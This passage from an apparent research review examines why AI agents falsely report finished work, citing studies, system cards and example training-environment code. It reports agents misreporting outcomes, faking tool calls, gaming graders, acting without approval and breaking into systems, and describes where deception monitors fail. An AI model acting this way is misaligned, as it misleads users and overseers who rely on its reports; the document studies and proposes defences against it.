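
"Unfaithful" covers false completion claims, but also wrong counts, mistaken explanations of bugs and claims that go further than the evidence, even ones that turn out to be true. The study doesn't give a separate figure for false completion claims, but at most 37% of reports can contain one.

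In a second part of the study, Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims from cases in which a user had challenged a report and the agent had then admitted the error. Overstated success was the largest category, with 235 claims (69%). Only 13 claims (4%) misstated which actions the agent had taken or what those actions had changed, and 21 (6%) misstated the result of a check. In these sessions, then, agents usually did some real work and overstated what it had achieved, and they rarely invented an action or contradicted an error message.

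Some of these cases are silent failures. In one, a user reported that tables were missing from a database. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them and said that the tables would now exist. But the routine discarded every command it received, because each one began with a comment. After restarting the server, the user saw the same errors. A bug in the project's code had in effect made the routine an always-succeeding stub.

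Other cases don't fit any of the four kinds, because every action worked and only the conclusion was wrong. One agent rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging at startup and tested it with a mock client, a simple stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that startup would no longer hang. But the mock client had never exercised the real services, and startup hung again when the user tried it.

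Twelve of the claims credited a result to the wrong version of the work. After pushing a fix, for example, an agent reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but for an older version, and the new one hadn't started yet. An agent makes the same mistake when it tests its code, changes it and then calls it "verified", because the earlier test doesn't cover the change.

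A language model can find many of these errors if it has the records. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a report and the preceding log and asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of those that human annotators had marked. Their detector, which guides the same model through the known patterns, found 87%, and 91% of its alarms were correct. These results are far better than those of Advani's judges, although the tasks differ and the annotators may have missed some of the same errors as the detector.

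### How a successful push became a false "Done"

In one case from the same study, a sequence of successful commands led to a false report. A user wanted an agent to bring a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project, up to date. The pull request came from an outside contributor, so its code was in the contributor's fork, a separate copy of the project's repository.

1. The agent merged the changes on its own machine, and 225 tests passed.
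2. It pushed the result, which means uploading it to a shared repository. The push succeeded, but it created a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request followed a branch in the fork.
3. The agent reported "Done."
4. The user looked at the pull request, saw that it still showed conflicts, and questioned the report.
5. The agent looked up which branch the pull request followed and pushed to a branch of that name. The pull request didn't change.
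6. It then found that it had been pushing to the main repository all along. It added the fork as a destination and pushed the merged code there.
7. It checked the pull request again. This time the pull request contained the new code and had no conflicts.

The tools' messages were all correct. The tests showed that the merged code worked, and the first push had uploaded it somewhere. But the user had asked for a change to the pull request, and the agent didn't look at the pull request until the user complained. Some agents in the storage study made the same kind of mistake.

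The second push also failed to update the pull request, but by then the agent was checking whether the pull request had changed, so it noticed the problem and kept looking. The same check before step 3 would have prevented the false report.

Most cases took up users' time but did little lasting damage. In the 286 cases that Yang and colleagues could trace, users needed an average of 4.3 more turns to resolve the disputed claim, and the median recorded working time was 5.6 minutes.

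### Complaints reveal only what users notice

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 coding sessions, a larger set that includes SWE-chat. A language model searched the logs for episodes where a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done, and a second pass removed the poorly supported ones. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of the remaining episodes to be genuine. Of the 16,118 episodes, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, such as a claim that a test or an upload had succeeded when the next turn showed otherwise.

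That percentage is a share of developers' objections, so it could rise simply because agents made fewer mistakes of other kinds. This may have happened between February 2025 and April 2026, when the share of inaccurate self-reporting grew but the overall number of episodes per user turn fell. The figures therefore don't show that false reports became more frequent.

Counting objections also misses any false claim that a developer accepted, or noticed and quietly fixed. SWE-chat allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 episodes of inaccurate self-reporting that Tang and colleagues had identified, which is about 21 for every 100 of SWE-chat's 5,785 sessions. When Yang and colleagues read one report from each of several hundred sessions, whether or not anyone had complained, they found unfaithful claims in 37 of every 100. Their broader definition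 accounts for some of the difference, but reading only one report per session would tend to lower their figure. Many unfaithful claims probably go unchallenged.

Public complaints are even harder to turn into a rate. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities about AI and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user hadn't expected. In 679 of them (10.3%), the agent misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. In a further 4.5%, the agent stopped before finishing.

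Mittal and colleagues then tested whether such counts reflect what users experience. They showed 73 frequent users of agents short scenarios covering 23 kinds of failure and asked whether they had experienced each one. The users' answers had almost no correlation with how often each failure appeared on Reddit (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The failures that users described before seeing any scenarios were no better a guide to which ones they had experienced. For example, 13 of the 16 people who rated flattery said they had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

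User complaints probably undercount false completion claims. Users rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice, and they placed misreported actions among the failures that were both serious and easy to miss. A user who never finds out that an email wasn't sent has nothing to post about. Complaints can also make failures look more common than they are, because people post about striking failures and seldom about the many tasks that went as planned. We therefore can't work out a rate per task from complaints alone.

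### Monitors see a different part of the problem

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a monitor that checked the reasoning of two models for deception in a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 and about 2.1% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning version.

These rates are much lower than those from the coding studies, but they are shares of all responses, and many ordinary ChatGPT questions require no action that an agent could falsely claim to have completed. Among responses that did involve an action, the share with a false completion claim could be higher. The rates also cover every kind of deception the monitor looked for, including minor ones such as leaving out citations the instructions required, so the share of all responses with a false completion claim must be lower than the total.

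The monitor also makes mistakes. In a test on OpenAI's own labeled conversations, 81% of its flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. If both figures held in real use, the false alarms and misses would nearly cancel out, and the true rates would be about 4.6% and 2.0%. But false alarms make up a larger share of flags when deception is rarer, so if the labeled set contained more deception than ordinary traffic does, the true rates would be lower.

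A more basic limitation is that the monitor will miss most silent failures. OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or the actions it took. An agent that writes "the tool failed, but I'll say it worked" in its reasoning is easy to catch. But if a mail service returns "success" and loses the message, the agent's reasoning and report will both treat the email as sent, so there is no mismatch for the monitor to detect. The monitor is therefore best at catching ignored errors and missing actions that the model's reasoning acknowledges.

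Developers have since begun to track false completion claims. According to Smyth and colleagues, the system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors that OpenAI found in coding traffic, and Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert something it knows is false. An operator's instructions could therefore affect how the model reports its work.

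Comparisons between model generations also depend on how easily each model can be monitored. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misaligned behavior, a category broader than false reports. OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor, so some of the drop could reflect behavior that the monitor no longer detects. Comparing a sample of Astra's reports with its tool records, as Yang and colleagues did for their coding agents, would avoid relying on the model's reasoning.

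## Are stubs the cause of false reports, or is it something else?

If always-succeeding stubs cause false completion claims, the claims should follow tool calls that the agent made, because a stub can affect an agent only when the agent calls it. The claims should be most common when the return value looks normal, because training on stubs weakens the agent's habit of checking outcomes faster than its habit of reading return values. They should also become rarer as developers let more calls fail in training.

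False claims do cluster around normal-looking replies, but this is poor evidence that stubs cause them, since any agent notices an explicit error more easily. The other two predictions are more informative.

### Many false claims don't follow a call

The four kinds of false claim fit the stub explanation unequally.

| Kind of false claim | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Silent failure | Good | The agent made the call, got a normal reply and looked no further |
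| Ignored error | Partial | An agent that learned "report done after the call" would ignore the error, but one that learned to report the return value wouldn't |
| Missing action | Poor | The agent made no call, so no tool replied |
| Partial work | Poor | The agent made nine calls out of twelve and also claimed the other three |

Stub training should even discourage agents from skipping actions or leaving work unfinished. When a stub stores nothing, the grader has little to examine except the agent's calls, so an agent that never calls `send_email` gets no reward unless the grader accepts the final report without checking the calls. Agents trained this way should make the expected calls reliably and make mistakes only afterward.

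Yet these two kinds are common. Many AppWorld agents declared success after reading data repeatedly and changing nothing, and agents in OverclaimBench claimed to have reviewed files they had never opened. OpenAI also asked its models questions about charts after removing the images. When the images were missing, o3's responses were deceptive 87% of the time, compared with 61% when its browsing tools were broken. A missing image isn't a failed tool call, so stubs seem unlikely to have taught o3 to invent what the chart showed.

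In the coding sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, agents mostly did real work and overstated what it had achieved. Stubs are also an unlikely cause there because a coding agent's main tool is a command line, which returns errors all the time. Developers can easily run a real one, so they have little reason to replace it with a stub.

Even silent failures fit the stub explanation less well than the table suggests. If an agent had learned from stubs that checking is pointless, we would expect it not to check at all. But the agents in the storage study had almost always read something back before making a false report, and the command-line agents that Luo and colleagues tested checked nearly every solution. Their fault was checking badly rather than skipping the check.

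Findings on ignored errors also cast doubt on stubs as the cause. Zhu and colleagues found almost no false claims after a visible failure when the user's request was neutral, but a great many when the user forced a choice between answers. If the agents had learned to write "done" after every call, they should have made false claims after neutral requests too.

### Training with failures helped, but perhaps only with similar failures

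GPT-5's low deception rate with broken browsers fits the third prediction, but OpenAI also rewarded the model for admitting failure, which could explain the low rate equally well.

Later OpenAI models give a less encouraging picture. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after it had begun training on impossible tasks. When these models left files unread, they claimed a complete review 48.4% of the time, and 93.6% of their reports were misleading once we include those that didn't mention the gap. All the tools in that test worked. Either the earlier training had little effect outside the situations it covered, or these false claims have a cause that broken tools don't address. (OpenAI may also have changed its training between the two generations.)

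An agent can also learn to deceive from broken tools if the grader rewards deception, so a rise in false reports after a developer replaced stubs with failing tools would not prove that the stubs had been harmless.

### Easy tasks could have the same effect as stubs

Smyth and colleagues suggest an explanation that includes stubs as a special case. Suppose tasks take so little effort in training that the model always does the work it reports. The difference between doing the work and claiming to have done it would then appear only in use, when the work becomes long or tedious but claiming it is still easy. This would again be goal misgeneralization, with easy tasks in place of stubs.

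This version can explain why an agent reports actions it never took. An agent that has reviewed every file in a hundred small folders may have learned to finish by writing "I reviewed every file", and may then write the same sentence about a large folder after reading only some of its files.

It also implies that false claims should be most common on the hardest work, but the evidence is mixed. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that cheating was concentrated on its hardest tasks. In AppWorld, though, false successes made up a larger share of declared failures on easy tasks than on hard ones. And in OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

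### Human writing supplies the words

The GPT-5 system card gives two sources of deception in models. A model may learn some deception from deceptive human text in pretraining, the first stage of training. It may learn more during reinforcement learning, where tricking a fallible grader can earn a high reward. This explanation doesn't mention stubs, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how much each source contributes.

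Training on honest human text could also produce false reports. People who write "I've sent the email" have usually sent it. If a model reproduces that sentence without sending an email, the report is false, even though most of its training examples were true.

The best evidence for imitation comes from an early version of o3, which Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at the research lab Transluce tested for *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). In clear cases of missing actions, the model claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so, and in one conversation it said it had used its own laptop.

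The Transluce researchers propose several hypotheses. One is that rewarding a model for correct final answers gives it no incentive to admit that it can't do something. Another is based on the fact that OpenAI's reasoning models don't keep their reasoning from one turn to the next. When a user asks how such a model reached an answer, it may make up a plausible history because it no longer has the record.

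Some commentators object that many of o3's claims are role-play rather than lying. For example, o3 has told users that it spent a weekend reading their documents. No user would believe this, and the model gains nothing if one does. But a person given the same task could say it truthfully, so the model may be filling in the details of a human character. The usual reply is that a language model grading o3's answers in training might have rewarded such details, whether or not they would fool a person. The claim to have run code on a laptop is also less pointless than the weekend claim, because a user who believes it has more reason to trust the result.

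Role-play explains the form of these claims well, but not why agents report success so much more often than they should. People also write a great deal about things they couldn't get to work, so a model that only imitated us would sometimes say that it had given up. Something else must make agents favor reporting success, and rewards are the obvious candidate.

### Graders can reward a report that sounds finished

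If a grader believes an agent's reports, training teaches the agent to write more convincing ones. Yang and colleagues point out that an evaluator "rewards the report rather than the work" when it credits a stated accomplishment without examining the records. The language models that Advani tested as judges had this weakness, since they gave higher ratings to runs that ended confidently.

Human graders can also mistake confidence for accuracy. Smyth and colleagues cite studies in which assertive answers seemed more factual to people but weren't, and in which training on human feedback made models more convincing without a matching gain in correctness. An agent that admits it skipped six files may therefore score lower than one that claims to have read them all. Smyth and colleagues didn't test whether such grading caused the false claims in their own results.

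GPT-5.1 is a rare case where a developer traced a model's misleading behavior to a particular reward. According to an OpenAI post quoted by the forum user Jayjader, a training bug rewarded the model for superficial use of its web tool. The model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, and this accounted for most of its deceptive behavior at release. OpenAI later included this behavior in its deception tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

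The bug resembles call-based grading, because the model earned reward for using a tool regardless of the result. The fault lay in the reward, so the model could learn the behavior without false success messages from the browser. A developer who replaced every stub with a working service could still make this mistake.

Models also seem to pay more attention to graders as training goes on. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how their environment was rewarding, grading or overseeing them over some stretches of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. Some agents have gone from reasoning about graders to trying to deceive them. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and METR found clear evidence of faked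 tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Faking a tool call is hard to explain as an assumption that a real call had worked.

### Models can learn to bluff without any stub

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested the effect of rewards directly. In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a short Python function is correct. If it answers "correct", it earns a reward b even when the function is buggy, because nobody checks the answer. If it answers "buggy", it must also supply an input, and it earns a reward r only if the function fails on that input.

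Let p be the share of the model's proposed inputs that work. An honest attempt earns pr on average and a bluff earns b, so the simplest prediction is that training preserves honesty when

pr/b > 1.

One of their models started with p = 0.735. If both rewards are 1, that model receives 0.735 on average when it is honest and 1 when it bluffs. The reward for a working input would have to be at least 1.36 times the reward for the unchecked answer for the model to do as well by being honest.

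The researchers trained models on this task, on logic puzzles and on school mathematics, where the unchecked answer was "I don't know". They counted a run as collapsed if the model ended up giving the honest answer on at most 20% of the items where the unchecked answer was wrong. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. Runs with pr/b well below 1 generally did, but some just below 1 avoided collapse because the model got better at the honest answer quickly enough.

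Another experiment rewarded honest answers at random, regardless of quality, at the rate the starting model would have earned the reward, so the average reward was the same at first. On one set of logic puzzles, with pr/b at 0.95, all four models trained with a real checker recovered from an early fall and ended 68% to 85% honest, while all four trained with the random reward collapsed. A reward that doesn't depend on whether the work is right gives the model no reason to improve, so honesty never becomes worthwhile. An always-succeeding stub creates a similar problem if the grader relies on its replies, because a misaddressed email earns the same reward as a correct one.

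Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments used no tools or stubs, so they show that the reward alone can cause bluffing. But the models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and they gave verdicts on short problems instead of reporting on their own actions. The experiments therefore don't show that the reward causes bluffing in the agents people use.

A working agent can have a stronger incentive to report falsely than in their task. When a task has become impossible, an outcome reward usually gives zero for admitting failure, so a false "done" earns more on average even if the grader accepts only one in ten.

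Rewards can also reinforce false statements that didn't help earn them. Smyth and colleagues note that training often assigns one score to a whole attempt. If an agent fixes a bug, passes the tests and then falsely says it checked the documentation, the score for the fix makes the false statement more likely too.

### A tool returned 492 and Claude reported 491

An agent may also replace a tool's answer with the one it expected. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model sometimes misrepresented wrong or surprising tool outputs, usually by claiming that the tool had returned the more likely result. Anthropic examined one case in detail, using a tool that gave the wrong answer to a math problem.

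1. The user's message described a program. While reading the description, the model worked out internally that the answer was 491.
2. The model called the tool, which returned 492.
3. As the model began to write its reply, two internal signals competed. One came from the tool's result and favored a number ending in 92. The other came from the model's earlier calculation and favored a number ending in 91.
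4. The earlier calculation won, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491.
5. After the model had written the number, features that Anthropic associates with deception and false information became active. (A feature is a pattern of activity inside a model that researchers have linked to a concept.)

Anthropic found the competing signals with an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another and the model's output. The researchers had first suspected a deliberate lie because of deception features. The graph supported a more innocent explanation, that the model wrote 491 because it drew on its own earlier work.

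Two other methods suggest that the model then registered the discrepancy. Anthropic had trained a version of the model to describe internal activity in words, and it described the activity just after "491" as reflecting a deceptive response. When Anthropic had the model write the user's next message, it wrote questions such as whether 491 was really the output. These questions are weaker evidence, because users also question correct answers and Anthropic doesn't report how often the model wrote such questions after an accurate report.

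This case changes what we should mean by an ignored return value, because the model took in the tool's number and the number influenced its reply, but a stronger signal outweighed it. Telling an agent to read tool output more carefully might not help much with this kind of error. The agent's knowledge of the right answer wouldn't protect the user either. The arithmetic behind 491 was correct, but the tool hadn't returned that number, so reporting it as the tool's output would have misled anyone trying to find out whether the tool was broken.

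Stubs would seem to teach an agent to trust a tool's reply, but Opus 4.6 favored its own answer over the reply. Both behaviors could still have the same origin. If tools in training nearly always returned what the model expected, copying the tool's answer and repeating its own would have earned the same reward, so training would not have taught the model to prefer the tool's answer when the two differed.

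But the attribution graph can't show whether that happened. It traces a computation in a model that has finished most or all of its training, and several training histories could have produced the same computation. The model might have learned from textbooks in which a calculation and its printed result agree, or from a grader that checked only whether the final number was right. To find the origin, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on tools that agree with their expectations to different degrees, then repeat the test.

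### Several causes can produce the same false report

Suppose an agent has to email twelve customers and the mail service returns an unfamiliar message, "accepted: 0 recipients". If the agent trained with stubs, the reply to a sent email has never mattered before. It may also already expect all twelve messages to go out. Its training rewarded finished tasks and gave nothing for admitting failure, and its training text contains many examples of people saying that emails are on their way. Any one of these might be enough for it to write "All twelve emails sent".

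Removing one cause may therefore change very little, even if it contributed to the problem. If a developer replaced the mail stub with a realistic service and saw no improvement, they couldn't conclude that the stub was harmless, because training might still reward the same false report.

Fixing one cause can also make another worse. Suppose a grader reads only the final report and accepts 80% of false claims. If the stubbed tools always succeed, this grader can't teach the agent to hide failed calls, because no calls fail. If the developer then makes one task in ten impossible and keeps the same grader, a false "done" earns an average reward of 0.8 on those tasks and an honest report earns nothing. The more realistic environment would then train the agent to lie about failures.

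The evidence that rewards cause false reports is stronger than the evidence that stubs do. Bottman and Oblomkov produced bluffing by changing rewards alone, and OpenAI traced a false impression in a released model to a reward bug. Rewards can also explain claims about actions that no agent attempted. Stubs remain a plausible contributor to silent failures after state-changing calls such as emails and orders, which developers have the most reason to stub.

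### An agent can make a false claim without meaning to deceive

Most studies that count false reports don't try to judge intent. Smyth and colleagues compare the report with the agent's own transcript. *MCAIR* (2026), which looks for signs of false reports inside models, defines them as a mismatch between the final report and the record of the run, "rather than as evidence of intentional deception". Researchers can count false reports this way, but they can't tell from the counts what the agents knew.

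A report can be false without being dishonest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs, while many earlier tests only checked whether its answers were true. It found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. If a mail service returns "success" but has lost the message, an agent that reports the message as sent is inaccurate but honest, because everything available to it supports the report.

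The Opus 4.6 case is harder to classify. The model's internal activity suggests that it noticed the discrepancy only after writing the number. It was at fault for not correcting the statement then, but we have no sign that it wrote the number to mislead.

The collapsed models in *Honesty Is a Race* still distinguished two kinds of logic puzzle internally, although they gave nearly the same answer to both. Before reinforcement learning began, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In ten collapsed models, the probe still ranked a random pair of puzzles, one of each kind, correctly 92% to 99% of the time, so confusion about the puzzles doesn't explain their answers. Whether the models were lying depends on whether a model can intend anything by its answer, which a probe can't show.

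Other evidence suggests that models sometimes know they are doing wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 occasionally takes reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity at the time indicates it is aware that the actions are transgressive. This evidence concerns actions rather than reports, so it doesn't show that models have the same awareness when they falsely claim to have completed a task.

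The clearest evidence of a motive comes from a model's written reasoning. In a simulated vending business run by Andon Labs, Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund and didn't send it. It considered telling her that the payment had gone through, rejected this as dishonest, and then weighed not replying because every dollar counted. Its instructions said that only its final bank balance would matter. The model knew it hadn't sent the money and could state what it would gain by hiding this. An agent that writes "done" after a stub's success message doesn't know that the action never happened and, as far as anyone can tell, has no motive to hide it.

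## Which changes to a training environment make checking pay off?

Stubs give agents an incentive to skip checking, but a developer can remove it, however many false reports the stubs cause. The `send_email` stub needs to store messages, return an identifier that a later step requires, and fail on some calls, sometimes without returning an error. The grader needs to compare the agent's final report with the stored messages. The failure rates and rewards in the code below are illustrative.

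### Storing messages and returning an identifier

```python
outbox = {}

def send_email(to, subject, body):
    message_id = new_random_id()
    outbox[message_id] = (to, subject, body)
    return {"status": "success"}

def list_outbox():
    return outbox
```

Once the stub stores sent messages, the agent can look for its message and notice a misspelled address. Storage alone doesn't teach an agent to check, because every call still succeeds. But it protects an existing habit of checking, which training can penalize when the stub stores nothing.

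Next, the developer changes the return line:

```python
    return {"status": "success", "message_id": message_id}
```

The task also gets longer, for example "email the customer, then save the message ID in her file". The ID is random, so the agent can get it only from the return value, and an agent that ignores return values fails. This trains the agent to read the field that the next step needs, but it could still copy the ID without ever looking at the status.

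*Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 30,395 training examples, 8,545 of which use two to four simulated services joined through shared records. Some of these tasks require the agent to carry an identifier or a finding from one service to another.

### Letting some calls fail

Visible failures go before the line that stores the message:

```python
    if to not in known_addresses:
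        return {"status": "error", "reason": "unknown address"}
    if random() < 0.03:
        return {"status": "error", "reason": "timeout"}
```

The agent now has to correct the address or try again, which trains it to respond to errors. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) trains this response as a separate step, in which the model diagnoses the error from the previous reply and then writes a corrected call. According to the paper, models without such training tend to repeat the failed call.

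A real timeout can also arrive after the message has gone out, so the environment should sometimes save the message to the outbox before returning a timeout. An agent that retries immediately will then send a second copy, while one that checks the outbox first will see that the message was already sent.

Silent failures need a branch that also comes before the storage line:

```python
    if random() < 0.03:
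        return {"status": "success", "message_id": new_random_id()}
```

This reply looks exactly like a real success, so the agent has to look in the outbox to discover the loss. If a later step uses the ID, the next tool will reject it, revealing the failure one step late. Some tasks should therefore end with the email, so that only a deliberate check can reveal the failure. This change trains agents to check outcomes, provided the grader detects the missing message.

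### Grading the outbox and the report

Call-based grading would miss the loss. A state-based grader compares the outbox with the message that the task required:

```python
def grade_state(outbox, expected):
    return 1.0 if list(outbox.values()) == [expected] else 0.0
```

This rejects missing, incorrect and duplicate messages. An agent that finds its email missing and sends it again now earns the full reward, which trains it to repair failures and gives it a reason to check. *Agent-Diff* (2026) grades agents on business software in a similar way, by how they change the stored state, and keeps the programming interfaces of the real services. The task must also require a change. Yuan and colleagues regenerate any task whose goal is already met at the start, since an agent could otherwise earn the reward by doing nothing.

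The last change makes the grader compare the agent's report with the outbox. To avoid having to interpret prose, it asks the agent to choose "sent" or "not sent":

```python
def grade(outbox, expected, report):
    was_sent = expected in outbox.values()
    if was_sent != (report == "sent"):
        return -0.5        # false report
    if not was_sent:
        return 0.3         # honest report of a failure
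    return grade_state(outbox, expected)
```

This trains accurate reporting in both directions, because an agent that sent the email and says it didn't also loses 0.5.

### Failures alone may not make checking worthwhile

The break-even formula shows how much the reporting rewards matter. A check pays when

p · d · (rR + (1 − r)h + f) > c,

where, as before, p is the silent failure rate, r the chance of repair, h the reward for an honest failure report and f the penalty for a false completion claim. The other quantities keep their base-case values (d = 0.9, R = 1 and c = 0.01), which gives these break-even failure rates:

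| Reporting rewards | Repair works 60% of the time | Repair is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0, f = 0 | 1.9% | Checking never pays |
| h = 0.3, f = 0 | 1.5% | 3.7% |
| h = 0, f = 0.5 | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| h = 0.3, f = 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Adding failures to a stub is not enough to reward checking if the agent can't repair them. For example, if the mail service stays down for the rest of the task, an agent graded only on the outbox gets the same grade whether or not it checks what happened. Meituan avoided this problem by keeping every task solvable, as did Chen and colleagues, while OpenAI added a reward for admitting failure.

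The penalty lowers the threshold more than the honesty reward does, partly because it is larger (0.5 versus 0.3) and partly because it applies in more cases. An agent that detects a failure avoids the penalty whether or not the repair works, but it gets the honesty reward only when the repair fails.

An agent may also truthfully report that the service accepted the email but the result is "unconfirmed". With a silent failure rate of 3% and the rewards in the last row, an agent that writes "sent" without checking earns 0.955 on average, and one that checks earns 0.978. A developer who wants the agent to prefer checking to reporting "unconfirmed", and "unconfirmed" to an unsupported "sent", would have to set the reward for "unconfirmed" between those two numbers, a narrow range that moves with the failure rate. If no tool can show the outcome, "unconfirmed" is the best available report and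 should earn more.

### A language model can write the stateful environment

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Agent World Model, a pipeline that reduces the work of building a stateful service by having a language model write the environments. Starting from 100 popular website domains, the pipeline produced 1,000 environments with 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks.

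For each environment, the model describes a service such as an online shop and writes ten tasks for it. It then designs a database, fills it with sample records, writes the tools that read and change those records, and writes code that compares the database before and after an agent's attempt. The pipeline runs the generated code and returns any errors to the model to fix. An average environment has about 18 database tables, 35 tools and 2,000 lines of code. Generating 100 environments with GPT-5 cost about $57 in model fees.

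These environments store and compare states. Many separate copies can also run at once, which partly answers the argument that stubs are faster. Wang and colleagues used 1,024 copies at each training step, and the trained agents improved on three benchmarks whose environments they hadn't practiced in. The environments are cheap, but the pipeline that produces them tolerates errors in up to 10% of its output at each stage. A bug may give an agent practice with failure, but it can also produce the wrong reward.

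### Two-thirds of failed ThinkingBox runs looked complete

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes an agent that told a traveler it had added a request for a quiet room, when the booking's field for special requests was still empty. ThinkingBox is a stateful environment with 507 benchmark tasks from retail, travel, insurance and internal support. It compares the final records with those a correct solution would leave, and accepts any sequence of calls that produces the correct records.

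Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* reports 121,680 runs by 12 models, of which 79,853 failed. In 67.24% of the failures, the agent had called at least one tool that changes records, the last tool reply contained no explicit error, and the agent's final message signaled completion. A grader that relied on those three signs would have rewarded about 53,700 failed runs. The records had a wrong value in 77.61% of failures, an unrequested change in 43.30%, and a missing change in 25.36%. Some runs had more than one of these errors.

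The 67.24% isn't a rate of false completion claims. In one task, a traveler wanted to move a $1,450 booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which required a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and truthfully told the traveler it was done. An outcome check of the room type alone would have passed. Catching this mistake would also require checking whether the agent had permission.

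*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) sorted the failed runs of 14 models by their main visible fault. On average, in 79.9% of them the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an empty search. In another 10.3%, a call succeeded but left the wrong state. Practice with visible failures might therefore help more in these tasks than practice with silent ones, even though the last reply in a failed run usually looks normal.

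### Training on the final records made the model more consistent

Microsoft then used the comparison as a reward, worth 1 if every requirement was met and 0 otherwise. It trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO for 50 steps on 187 tasks that weren't in the benchmark. The untrained model would probably pass each of these tasks between 8% and 90% of the time. Microsoft chose this range because GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt at a task gets the same reward. The filter also removes the reliably solved tasks, where GRPO discourages checking most strongly.

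| Result on the 507 benchmark tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs passed | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Tasks passed on all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |
| Model cost per successful run | $0.177 | $0.139 |

The trained model left the unapproved hotel booking unchanged in all 20 attempts. Microsoft also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, with the same kind of reward, and its pass rate rose from 5.65% to 13.33%.

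These results show that a state-based reward can improve an agent on similar new tasks. They don't isolate the effect of grading the state. Doing that would require training a second copy of the model on the same tasks with call-based grading. Pass rates also don't show whether the model learned to check its work or just made fewer mistakes to begin with.

The reward also leaves out most of what the report grader above would add. In 477 of the 507 benchmark tasks, Li and colleagues grade only the records, so a run can pass no matter how the agent describes the result. An agent that leaves the wrong records earns zero whether or not it admits this, so h and f in the formula are both zero.

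### Saved states let a developer train one decision

An ordinary outcome reward applies to a whole attempt, including steps that had nothing to do with the result. Yuan and colleagues instead compare individual steps taken from the same saved state. They first trained a 30-billion-parameter model to imitate runs that had passed a program's checks. Then they stopped some of the trained model's runs at selected points, sampled different next steps from each saved state, and let each version continue. Where one version succeeded and another failed, they used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to raise the probability of the step that had led to success relative to the one that had led to failure.

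| Benchmark | Before training | After imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 52.4 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| BFCL v4, multi-turn | 30.4 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| MCP-Atlas | 16.9 | 52.8 | 56.2 |

Most of the gain came from imitation, but the preference step added two to three points on each test. The same approach could be used to train checking. A developer could save the state just after `send_email` has returned "success" without storing the message. In one continuation from that state, the agent reports "sent", while in another it opens the outbox and sends the email again. Only the second passes, so training would reinforce opening the outbox. The scores above measure general task completion, so we don't know how well this would work for checking, or whether the model would then also check emails that had gone out normally.

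### Predicting the result before making the call

In *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, Guo, Domingues and colleagues (2025) trained a small Cohere model to predict what would happen after its own tool calls. Their method, dynamics modelling (DyMo), adds logged examples to the training data, each containing a request, a call and its result. During reinforcement learning, the model also learns to predict the actual result of each call it generates. Given a user's request, the model can then write several calls, predict the result of each and choose the one most likely to succeed.

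After learning from the logs, the model correctly predicted whether a call would pass or fail 93.6% of the time, compared with about 71% for always guessing the more common outcome. The extra examples also raised how often the model declined to call a tool when none was suitable, from 58% to 76%. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 83.6% overall with prediction training and 80.3% without it. Choosing among 64 candidates instead of using just one raised the score from 85.8% to 90.7%. The model can also decline to act if it predicts that its calls will fail.

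An always-succeeding stub would make this training useless, because a model that predicted "success" for every call would always be right. With the rebuilt mail service, the model could learn that an unknown address leads to an error. But it couldn't know before a call that the service would lose that particular message at random. DyMo can help an agent avoid a bad call, but the agent still needs to check the outcome afterward. The experiments also covered only single calls with two possible outcomes, which are much simpler than a long task in which one change affects the next.

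### More checking has costs

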